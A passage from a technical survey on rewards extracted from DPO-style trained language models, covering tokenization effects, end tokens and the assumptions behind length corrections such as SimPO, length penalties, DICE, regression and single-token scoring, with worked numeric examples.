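| German, gpt-oss | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Code, typical | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Hindi, GPT-2 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Token counts per word are hard to compare because a word of code isn't equivalent to a word of English, and translations differ in their number of words. Comparing token counts for texts with the same meaning avoids this problem, and the differences can be even larger. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that one language can need up to about fifteen times as many tokens as another to express the same content.

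Token counts also change between models from the same company. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produce roughly 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text. If the summed reward stayed the same, the average per token would be about 23% lower. In the paper's token counts for Wikipedia articles, Claude Opus 4.8 used 50% more tokens than the median model on average across the EU's 24 official languages. The excess was 11% for Bulgarian and 92% for German.

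Most uses of an extracted reward compare responses in the same language, which cancels much of this variation. It doesn't cancel when one response explains a method in English and the other gives the code, or when one contains a table of numbers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*), so a ten-digit number takes four tokens.

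The table probably overstates the effect, because drift can vary from token to token. When a tokenizer cuts a rare word into four pieces, the last pieces are often almost certain given the first ones. If both models give a piece a probability of at least 0.999, its term is within about 0.001 nats of zero. Measuring the average term per token and per byte, separately for code and for each language, would show whether token count or byte count predicts the error better.

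### The probability of a string

So far, the probability of a text has meant the probability of its canonical tokenization. But a language model can write the same text with other tokens, and each of these sequences has its own probability. The exact probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all of them:

$$\pi(s\mid x)=\sum_{t\,\to\, s}\pi(t\mid x)$$

Here $t\to s$ means that the token sequence $t$ spells out $s$. The number of such sequences grows exponentially with the length of $s$. Geh and colleagues count more than $10^{267}$ for the abstract of their paper, and they prove that computing the exact sum is intractable in general.

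In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated how much a text's log-likelihood changes when its non-canonical tokenizations are included. They sampled 30 tokenizations of each text, favouring likely ones, and weighted each to correct for its chance of being drawn. They tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, mostly on texts of 800 tokens. Including the other tokenizations usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%. For 90% of the words and other short blocks in Wikipedia text, the sampling procedure gave the canonical tokenization a probability above 0.999. The main exceptions were long, rare words such as "temnospondyls".

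A gap of 0.5% sounds negligible, but it is a percentage of the log-likelihood, which is far larger than a typical log-ratio. The last column of this table converts the gaps measured by Chirkova and colleagues from bits per character to nats:

| Model and text | Relative gap | Gap per 1,000 characters (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 0.10% | 0.6 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% | 3.5 |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.98% | 4.1 |
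| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2, White House speeches | 1.99% | 14.1 |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.56% | 21.3 |

In the earlier question-answering example, correct and wrong answers differed by 10 nats. Several of these gaps are that large, so the extracted reward is reliable only if the policy and the reference model have nearly the same gap.

Later work supports the basic result but casts some doubt on the estimates. Geh and colleagues also found that the canonical probability was usually very close to the estimated total for newer models, including Llama 2 7B. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) then tested the kind of sampling that Geh and colleagues had used. They added up the probabilities of many distinct non-canonical tokenizations to get a lower bound on the true non-canonical total. The sampling estimate fell below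 this bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Pohl and colleagues still found most of the probability on the canonical tokenization, so the correction may be larger than estimated but still not large relative to the total probability.

### When the tokenization errors cancel

Let $c_\pi(s)$ be the share of a string's probability that the policy places on the canonical tokenization $\tau(s)$, and $c_{\text{ref}}(s)$ the same share for the reference model. Then, for a given prompt,

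$$\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}=\log\frac{\pi(\tau(s))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau(s))}+\log\frac{c_{\text{ref}}(s)}{c_\pi(s)}$$

The last term is the error from using only the canonical tokenization. It disappears when the two shares are equal, however small they are.

If the reward depends only on the text, every tokenization of a response earns the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies each one's probability by the same factor. The shares are therefore equal for the optimal policy, and the canonical log-ratio equals the string's log-ratio.

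Training doesn't guarantee this away from the optimum, because preference datasets normally contain only canonical tokenizations. A single rare word can have a large effect. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist" accounted for only 0.04% of the word's probability, while another tokenization accounted for 99.48%. If training raised the canonical share to 0.4% without changing the word's total probability, the canonical log-ratio would rise by 2.3 nats, even though the policy would be no more likely to write the word.

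The reference model affects how much cancels. Zheng and colleagues gave models prompts with random non-canonical tokenizations. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. But base models wrote nonsense after prompts cut into single characters, and most of the improvement over base models came from supervised fine-tuning. This makes equal shares less plausible when the denominator is the base model than when it is the fine-tuned model that preference training started from. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments tested how models respond to unusually tokenized prompts, not how much probability they give to unusual tokenizations of a response.

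Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, treat the probability on non-canonical sequences as a mistake to remove. Their preferred correction divides every canonical probability by the total probability of all canonical sequences. For a fixed prompt, this divisor is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared. A version that needs less computation rules out non-canonical tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities. Its total correction varies from text to text, so it can change the ranking of responses. With Llama 3.1 8B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this correction averaged 2.4 bits, or about 1.7 nats, per text.

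Researchers who score a model's own responses should keep the tokens that the model generated. If they save only the text and tokenize it again, they may compute the log-ratio for a different token sequence. Geh and colleagues found that as generated sequences became longer, they less often matched the tokenizer's own encoding of the same text (the canonical tokenization), mostly in code and non-English text.

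### End tokens, chat markers and truncation

The probability of a complete response includes the probability of stopping after its last word. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) distinguishes this from a prefix probability, which is the chance that a text begins with the given words, whatever follows. Suppose the policy and the reference model both begin a response with "Yes" with probability 0.6, but the policy then stops 90% of the time and the reference model stops half the time. The log-ratio of "Yes" is zero without the end token, but including it changes the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.30 and the log-ratio to 0.59.

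In an average, the end token matters most for short responses. If the other terms average 0.30 and the end token's term is −2, including it lowers the average to 0.09 for a 10-token response but only to 0.295 for a 500-token response. Counting the end token can therefore make an averaged reward depend on length, even if the end token's term is the same in every response.

Chat models also use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The markers before the response belong to the prompt, so their terms are the same for all responses and cancel. The closing marker can distort the reward if the reference model is a base model whose training data rarely included it. If the policy gives the marker a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it one in a million, the marker alone adds 13.7 nats to the reward. Only responses that finish before the length limit get this bonus.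 It is safer to score the end of the response using each model's own usual end marker, so that both probabilities describe the same event.

The summed reward of a truncated response reflects the value of its opening instead of the reward of a finished answer, so truncated and complete responses shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

### Models with different tokenizers

If one model splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens" and another splits it into "T" and "okens", their first terms cover different pieces of text, so subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful per-token term. The totals can still be compared, because both models assign a probability to the same full string. But the canonical shares come from different tokenizers, so there is less reason to expect the errors from ignoring other tokenizations to cancel.

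*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) presents a way to convert a model from one BPE vocabulary to another if both vocabularies start from the same basic characters or bytes. The converted model is statistically equivalent to the original, so its terms can be paired with those of a model that uses the new vocabulary.

Many pairs of models don't need a conversion because they share a tokenizer. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), on the gap between English and Bengali performance, evaluated ten models that used only four vocabularies. For example, a version of Llama trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same tokenizer as Llama 3.

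### Rewards tied to particular tokens

The choice of tokens can matter even when their number is the same. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares extracted rewards with explicit reward models. An explicit model computes its reward from the hidden representation of the finished response, the list of numbers the network produces after reading it. Razin and colleagues trained both types from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss.

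To see why the two might generalize differently, they examined one small training step on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$ and asked how it changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$. They assumed that the hidden representations $h$ stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\ h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

The new response gains reward if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Since representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase can gain too. For an extracted reward, the change is proportional to

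$$\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_w)\,\big\langle h_{\bar y_{<k}},h_{y_{w,<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_l)\,\big\langle h_{\bar y_{<k}},h_{y_{l,<l}}\big\rangle$$

The sums run over every pair of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. The coefficient $\rho_{k,l}$ is positive if the two tokens are identical but can be negative if they differ, especially when each would be likely in the other's place. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

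One-token answers make the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose annotators prefer "Yes" to "No", and a training step raises the score of "Yes" before normalization by 0.01 and lowers that of "No" by 0.01:

| Answer | Initial probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.009 |
| No | 0.3 | −0.011 |
| Sure | 0.2 | −0.001 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.001 |

The extracted rewards for "Sure" and "Never" change only because the probabilities must add up to 1, so they change by the same amount. Both rewards start at zero, so they remain equal throughout training. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses with fixed representations, accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, with ties counted as half. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

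In a practical test with longer responses, they asked four small models whether they agreed with various statements. They wrote four responses that expressed agreement, labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. The explicit reward models and the extracted rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the extracted rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. With only eight responses in the training data, the models had little chance to learn that different words could express the same opinion.

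The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the chat setting, Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code. In the mathematics setting, they trained on RewardMATH, a set of solutions to mathematics problems, and used the mathematics part of another benchmark, RewardBench, to test a change of wording. The table shows average accuracy:

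| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

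In the mathematics setting, the extracted reward's accuracy fell almost to chance when the wording changed, although RewardBench may differ from RewardMATH in other ways too. The chat results are less clear. The extracted reward was less accurate than the explicit reward on reworded responses, but its accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit reward. Most of that gap already existed on the original test set. Razin and colleagues argue that this set also tests new wording, because its responses resemble the training data in meaning but use different tokens. The extracted reward did better than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, so it isn't worse at every kind of generalization.

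They also tested whether extracted rewards do worse because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. The language model couldn't generate any correct routes, but the reward extracted from it identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward.

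Translating the responses changes both their wording and their token counts. If French needs 1.5 tokens per word and English 1.3, a 100-word difference between two responses grows from 130 tokens to 150, assuming the translations have the same number of words as the originals. Per-token drift would then influence the ranking more. Separate results for pairs whose translated responses have equal token counts would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the unfamiliar tokens themselves.

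## Corrections for length and what each assumes

Researchers can correct for length by adjusting the log-ratios of a finished model or by changing the training loss so that the model learns a different score. The two approaches often use the same formula, so they are easy to confuse. A correction that suits one model can create a length effect in another.

### Matching the score to the training loss

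Many preference losses have the form $-\log\sigma(f(y_w)-f(y_l))$, where $f$ is a score computed from the model's probabilities. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are plentiful and training fully minimizes the loss, then differences in $f$ equal differences in the annotators' reward. The score to extract is therefore the $f$ that the developers used in the loss.

In DPO, $f$ is $\beta$ times the summed log-ratio. Length-normalized DPO, which the developers of *Limite 1B* used, replaces the sum with the mean per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference model and use the mean log-probability. Park and colleagues keep the sum and add a term for length. With $S$ for the log-ratio of a response and $|y|$ for its number of tokens, the scores are:

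| Training loss | Score that estimates the annotators' reward |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta S$ |
| Length-normalized DPO | $\beta S/\lvert y\rvert$ |
| SimPO | $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\lvert y\rvert$ |
| DPO with a length penalty | $\beta S+\alpha\lvert y\rvert$ |

Extracting the wrong score from a model can produce a very different ranking of responses. Meng and colleagues examined UltraFeedback training pairs where a DPO model's extracted reward favoured the preferred response. In almost half of them, the model gave the preferred response a lower mean log-probability than the rejected one.

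SimPO needs one more adjustment because its loss also subtracts a margin $\gamma$ from the difference between the two scores. With $\gamma=1$ and a single pair, the loss is lowest at a score gap of about 1.65 when the true reward gap is 1, and about 3.96 when it is 3. The better response still scores higher, but the score gap no longer matches the gap in the annotators' reward.

The right score also depends on the training stage. The mean log-ratio is the right score for the Limite checkpoint that DPO produced, measured against the model DPO started from. The same justification does not apply to the finished model, which after DPO went through three runs of reinforcement learning, two stages of supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of averaging between checkpoints.

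### Three responses and their rankings

Corrections made after training can disagree completely. Suppose three responses to one prompt have the following lengths and log-ratios:

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 400 | 50 | |
| Sum (nats) | 4 | 6 | 3 | B, A, C |
| Mean per token | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.060 | C, A, B |
| Sum minus 0.01 per token | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | A, C, B |

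Summing the reward over tokens is right if the policy is optimal. Subtracting 0.01 per token from that sum is right if the policy has a drift of exactly 0.01 per token. Taking the mean over tokens is right if the developers trained the model on means.

The choice of penalty matters as much as the choice of method. B ranks first for penalties below 0.0067 nats per token, A for penalties between 0.0067 and 0.02, and C for larger ones. Im and colleagues measured average terms of −0.16 to −0.48 nats on dataset text. These values are far outside this range and have the opposite sign to a drift that favours long responses. A penalty chosen without measuring the model could therefore put any of the three first.

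### Dividing by the number of tokens

Suppose a log-ratio consists of a fixed part $a$, which contains the reward, and a drift of $\mu$ nats per token. Dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives

$$\frac{a+\mu n}{n}=\mu+\frac{a}{n}$$

Dividing the log-ratio by response length makes the drift the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. But the division also shrinks the part of the log-ratio that doesn't grow with length, and shrinks it more for longer responses. Dividing after training is therefore right only if the whole log-ratio, including the reward, grows in proportion to length.

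An optimal policy has no drift, so dividing can only do harm. In the question-answering example, every correct answer has a log-ratio of 0.69 nats and every wrong one −9.31:

| Tokens | Correct answer, mean per token | Wrong answer, mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0069 | −0.0931 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | −0.0093 |

The sums don't depend on length, but the means favour short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. A plot of these means against length would show a strong relationship that comes from dividing by length.

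Dividing by length also brings back the prompt constant $V(x)$, which normally cancels. If the reference model could write many better answers to the prompt in the three-response example, $V(x)$ would be higher and all three log-ratios would be lower by the same amount, say 10 nats, even though the quality of the responses had not changed. The sums would be −6, −4 and −7, so their ranking would not change. The means would be −0.06, −0.01 and −0.14, so B would move from last to first and C from first to last.

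### Training on the mean log-ratio

*Limite 1B* instead divides by response length during training, and argues that this averaging keeps the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer responses. The argument concerns the score, which does not depend on length if the annotators' reward doesn't, but the policy can still change its response lengths.

To see why, set $\beta$ times the mean log-ratio equal to the reward plus a constant $c(x)$ for the prompt, and solve for the policy:

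$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{|y|\,(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}$$

The constant $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Length now appears in the exponent, so two responses with equal rewards but different lengths have different log-ratios.

Suppose a reference model gives a quarter of its probability to each of four kinds of answer: correct or wrong, with 100 or 500 tokens. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and $\beta=5$, the value used for Limite. Solving for $c(x)$ gives:

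| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | Sum (nats) | β × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.25 | 0.307 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0.25 | below 0.001 | −19.80 | −0.99 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0.25 | below 0.001 | −98.98 | −0.99 |

The means recover the reward gap of 1 exactly. The sums are higher for long correct answers than for short ones, and 79 nats lower for long wrong answers than for short wrong ones. The average response grows from 300 tokens to 377, although longer answers received no extra reward. With ordinary DPO, the optimal policy would have kept long and short correct answers equally likely.

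Limite's test results are consistent with such a change. After DPO, accuracy rose by 4.2 to 9.5 percentage points on all seven mathematics benchmarks when the model had a 128,000-token context. With 64,000 tokens, it rose on three and fell on four, by 1.5 to 4.9 points. Longer solutions would reach the smaller limit more often. The two sets of runs also used different concurrency settings, so confirming this explanation would require comparing response lengths before and after DPO.

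The training pairs are another possible cause. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred solutions and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so the labels record which model wrote a solution rather than a judgement of it. Any consistent difference in length between the two models' solutions would be part of the reward the policy learned.

### Leaving out the reference model

SimPO's score is the mean log-probability under the trained policy, multiplied by a constant. It has a simple interpretation as an extracted reward. Let the reference model choose every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. Each token then has a reference log-probability of $-\log N$, and the mean log-ratio is

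$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{1/N}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\log N$$

The last term is the same for all responses and cancels. SimPO's score is therefore equivalent to a length-normalized log-ratio against a model that writes random tokens. Any fluent text scores well against such a model. Before any preference training, a response made of common phrases can score higher than one full of rare technical terms. If annotators preferred the technical answer, training has to overcome this difference.

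The interpretation also explains why SimPO needs the division. In a sum, the term would be $|y|\log N$, or about 11.5 nats per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, and leaving it out would no longer be harmless. Meng and colleagues tested the method with and without division on two versions of Mistral 7B. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
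|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO without division | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

When the sum wasn't divided by length, the models wrote long, repetitive text. Liu, Liu and Cohan's model also wrote much longer responses when they trained it on summed log-probabilities without a reference model. DPO also uses a sum, but it did better because it divides by the reference probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that log-probabilities need a correction for length, but it doesn't show that log-ratios need the same one.

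Meng and colleagues justify using the mean log-probability per token by saying that text generation approximately maximizes it. This is truer of some search procedures, such as beam search, than of ordinary sampling, which draws each token according to its probability without maximizing anything. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for why SimPO works.

### When division over-corrects

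Dividing a log-probability by length can reverse the length effect instead of removing it. The opening of a response is often hard to predict, and later tokens become easier as the context grows. Suppose the opening lowers the log-probability by 20 nats and every token lowers it by another 1 nat. The mean log-probability is then −1.4 for a response of 50 tokens and −1.04 for one of 500. The short response scores higher by the sum but lower by the mean, even if the two are equally good.

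Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between mean log-probability and length on held-out responses, and found 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without division by length. All three are positive, so the mean favoured longer responses even in the model trained on it. SimPO's correlation was similar to that of the model before preference training, which suggests that most of it comes from longer text being more predictable rather than from the preference data.

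These are correlations of log-probabilities, so they don't show how strongly an extracted reward depends on length. They also don't predict how long a model's responses will be. DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO, but its responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

Dividing by length can also teach a model to stop in the wrong places. *REFA* (2024), which proposes a method for training without a reference model, describes how models trained on length-normalized scores learn to end poor responses early. If the per-token mean tends to rise with length, cutting a poor response short easily lowers its score, and the model can reduce the loss without learning what was wrong with the content. Much of the learned preference would then be in the probability of the end token, so a score that omits that token would not capture it.

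### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

Park and colleagues build the penalty into the objective. They subtract $\alpha$ for every token from the reward before maximizing it, so the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Let $S$ again be the log-ratio of a response, here under the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the annotators' reward gives

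$$r(x,y)=\beta S+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

The sign of the last term can look wrong for a penalty. The policy learned to maximize $r-\alpha|y|$, so its log-ratio already contains the deduction, and recovering $r$ means adding it back. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model gives the penalized loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta S_w-\beta S_l+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\right)$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$, one of the values that Park and colleagues used for the HH dialogues, and the preferred response is 50 tokens longer. The length terms contribute 0.5, which alone predicts that annotators choose this response 62% of the time. If they do, training on the pair has no average effect on the policy, and its log-ratios stay equal. When the preferred response is shorter, the length terms lower its predicted probability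 of being chosen, and the pair gets more weight in training.

A small $\alpha$ has a large effect on the policy because the optimal log-ratio contains $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, each extra token lowers the log-ratio by 0.1 nats, so 100 extra tokens make a response about 22,000 times less likely than it would be without the penalty.

Penalized models trained at $\beta=0.05$ had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR than ordinary DPO models trained at $\beta=0.5$, whose responses were similar in length. The judge, GPT-4, tends to prefer longer answers, but that preference can't explain the gain when average lengths match.

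The derivation leaves the annotators' reward unchanged and adds a length penalty chosen by the developers, so it doesn't assume that annotators were wrong to prefer longer responses. Someone who extracts $\beta S$ from such a model and treats it as the annotators' reward will wrongly conclude that the annotators disliked length, because $\beta S$ includes the developers' penalty. The sign of the length terms also needs checking. Meng and colleagues list this loss among the alternatives to SimPO but print those terms with the opposite sign, which would train a model to favour longer responses.

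### Choosing the penalty after training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, apply a penalty to a model that ordinary DPO has already trained. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores each one by

$$\beta S-\alpha|y|$$

The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a new training pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected one. The model then goes through another round of DPO on its own pairs. Here $|y|$ is the length of the text string, not the number of tokens, so the penalty doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

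DICE subtracts a length penalty from the extracted reward, while Park and colleagues add one, because their policies were trained differently. Park and colleagues' policy had learned a penalized reward, so they added the penalty back to recover the original. The policy in DICE was trained without a penalty, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its extracted reward is too high for long responses. Applying the DICE formula to a model trained with a penalty would deduct for length twice.

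To set $\alpha$, DICE searches for the value that makes preferred and rejected responses equally long on average. In the first round, the preferred responses were 1,031 characters longer on average than the rejected ones with no penalty, and 21 characters shorter with $\alpha=0.023$. This penalty lowers the score by 23 points for every 1,000 extra characters, so the uncorrected score must have risen steeply with length. That agrees with what Park and colleagues found on their DPO models' own responses.

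Chen and colleagues justify the target of equal average lengths by pointing to UltraFeedback, where preferred and rejected responses have almost the same length on average. But those pairs contain different responses, selected in a different way. The target would be right for DICE if the best and worst of the model's own 16 responses had the same average length. If the best ones are longer because they are more complete, the search removes part of the real difference in quality. Annotators could supply a better target by picking the best and worst of the 16 responses for a small set of prompts. The developers would then choose the $\alpha$ that reproduces the length gap between the best and worst picks.

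The target also lets errors on different prompts cancel out. Chen and colleagues describe it as minimizing the average absolute difference in length, but their formula takes the absolute value of the average difference. If preferred responses were 500 characters too long on coding questions and 500 too short in conversation, the formula would give zero.

Training with other values of $\alpha$ shows how easily a penalty can go too far. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for Zephyr-7B when all new pairs came from DICE:

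| α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Doubling the penalty cut the average length by more than half and lowered the raw win rate below the model's 10.7% before DICE. The chosen value did best, but only three were tested, so the optimum could be noticeably higher or lower. When half of the pairs came from the original dataset, the chosen penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.9% to 19.0% and lowered the raw win rate from 19.1% to 17.7%. Whether it helped in that case depends on whether the judge was right to favour the longer responses.

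Chen and colleagues also found that the extracted reward agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 69.8% of 500 pairs from the first round of DICE, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. The comparison favours the extracted reward, because DICE builds its pairs from the responses with the highest and lowest extracted rewards after the penalty. Pairs that this reward could barely separate, where it would make most of its mistakes, were therefore unlikely to be included.

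### Removing length by regression

Regression estimates the penalty from the scores themselves. It fits a straight line to the log-ratios of several responses to the same prompt against their lengths, then scores each response by its signed vertical distance from the line. In the three-response example, the slope is 0.0079 nats per token. The distances are 0.33 for A, −0.05 for B and −0.28 for C, so A ranks first and C last.

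The slope measures more than drift. If the per-token drift is $\mu$, the expected slope across responses to one prompt is

$$\mu+\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)}$$

Regressing out length is right if the true reward is uncorrelated with length among the responses it is applied to. Otherwise, regression removes the genuine relationship between reward and length along with the drift.

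Reasoning problems can violate this assumption. Suppose the policy is optimal, all correct solutions have 1,000 tokens and a log-ratio of 0.69, and all wrong ones have 2,000 tokens and a log-ratio of −9.31. The line then has a slope of −0.01 and passes through every solution. The correction therefore gives all solutions a score of zero, even though the original log-ratios perfectly separated the correct ones from the wrong ones.

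When answers can be checked, one can avoid this problem by fitting the slope separately for correct and wrong solutions, so that the reward is the same within each fit. If the two slopes agree, they estimate the drift, which one can then subtract from the log-ratios of new responses to similar prompts. If they differ, no single penalty per token will correct for length. The responses used for the estimate should also come from the same kind of author as those to be scored. Amram's regression in the study of hidden instructions was instead a check on how much of a result length could explain.

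### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

A drift that is the same for every token cancels if both scores cover the same number of tokens. SamPO draws an equal number of tokens at random from each response. LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one. POET, a training method from 2025, cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one.

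Truncation can also correct for length after training, but it then compares the reward of the complete shorter response with the value of the longer one's opening. This comparison is fair only if the opening of the longer response already determines how good the whole will be. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that judgments based on openings agree closely with annotators' choices in one public dataset, so the assumption may be reasonable for ordinary chat, but it is much less reasonable for a proof with an error in its last step.

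In the question-answering example, suppose a long answer reaches the cut at a point where the reference model would still be right half the time, as it was at the start. Its truncated log-ratio is then zero, whatever happens afterwards:

| | Short answer, complete | Long answer, truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wrong | −9.31 | 0 |

The short correct answer now scores 0.69 nats higher than the long correct one. Among wrong answers, the long one scores 9.31 nats higher because its mistake comes after the cut. The full sums would have been equal in both cases.

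Truncation has another weakness when there are more than two responses. The score of a response depends on the length of its opponent, so the comparisons can go round in a circle. Let X have 10 tokens, Y 20 and Z 30, with these running totals:

| | After 10 tokens | After 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | – |
| Y | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 4 |

X beats Y by 2 to 1, Y beats Z by 5 to 4, and Z beats X by 3 to 2. Cutting all responses to the length of the shortest one avoids this cycle but discards even more text.

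### Reading one designated token

Yang and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. Their method, LaSeR, reads the probability of one special token immediately after the end of a solution. They treat checking a solution as a separate task in which the model gives its verdict with a single token. The token $z_c$ stands for "correct" and earns a reward of 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. Applying the optimal-policy formula to this task gives the score

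$$r_s=\beta_v\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_c\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_c\mid x,y)}$$

where $\beta_v$ is the penalty weight for the checking task. There is only one term, so no errors can add up over the solution.

The formula leaves out a normalizing constant, which now depends on the solution as well as the prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that this constant is close to 1 if the reference model almost never writes $z_c$ at that point. For a correct solution, the constant is $1+p\,(e^{1/\beta_v}-1)$, where $p$ is the reference model's probability of writing $z_c$. For the unused special token they chose for their Qwen models, $p$ is about $e^{-23}$, so at $\beta_v=0.1$ the constant exceeds 1 by about two parts in a million.

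A common word such as "Yes" would be riskier. Yang and colleagues put the probability of common tokens below $e^{-9}$. If the probability were $e^{-9}$, the constant would be about 3.7, and omitting it would shift the score by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To train the model to produce this score, Yang and colleagues add to the reinforcement learning loss a squared penalty that pulls $r_s$ towards 1 for correct solutions and towards 0 for wrong ones. For a correct solution, the target probability of $z_c$ is $e^{10}\times e^{-23}=e^{-13}$, about two in a million. The score thus depends on the probability of a token that the model almost never generates. The reference probability varies so little between solutions that a constant can replace it, so there is no need to run the reference model.

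LaSeR measured how well models judged their own solutions on five mathematics benchmarks, using the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B averaged 77.6% after LaSeR training, compared with 38.8% for a version trained without the extra penalty and prompted to check its solutions. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 76.8% on the LaSeR model's solutions. Accuracy in solving the problems hardly changed, at 45.5% with LaSeR and 45.0% without.

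These comparisons don't include the summed log-ratio or its mean, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding length effects. A reward read from a single token can also depend on length, because wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer and a model that learns to predict correctness can use length as a clue. This would help where the pattern holds but would penalize correct solutions that need many steps. The method was also less reliable outside mathematics, with an F1 score of only 65–70% during training on general reasoning questions.

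LaSeR can't recover a reward from a model that was trained without it. Nothing in that model's training has tied the probability of an unused token to the quality of the solution, so the token's log-ratio would be meaningless. Even in a LaSeR model, the score predicts whether an answer checker would accept the solution, rather than measuring how training changed the probability of writing it.

### Training a separate network on the difference

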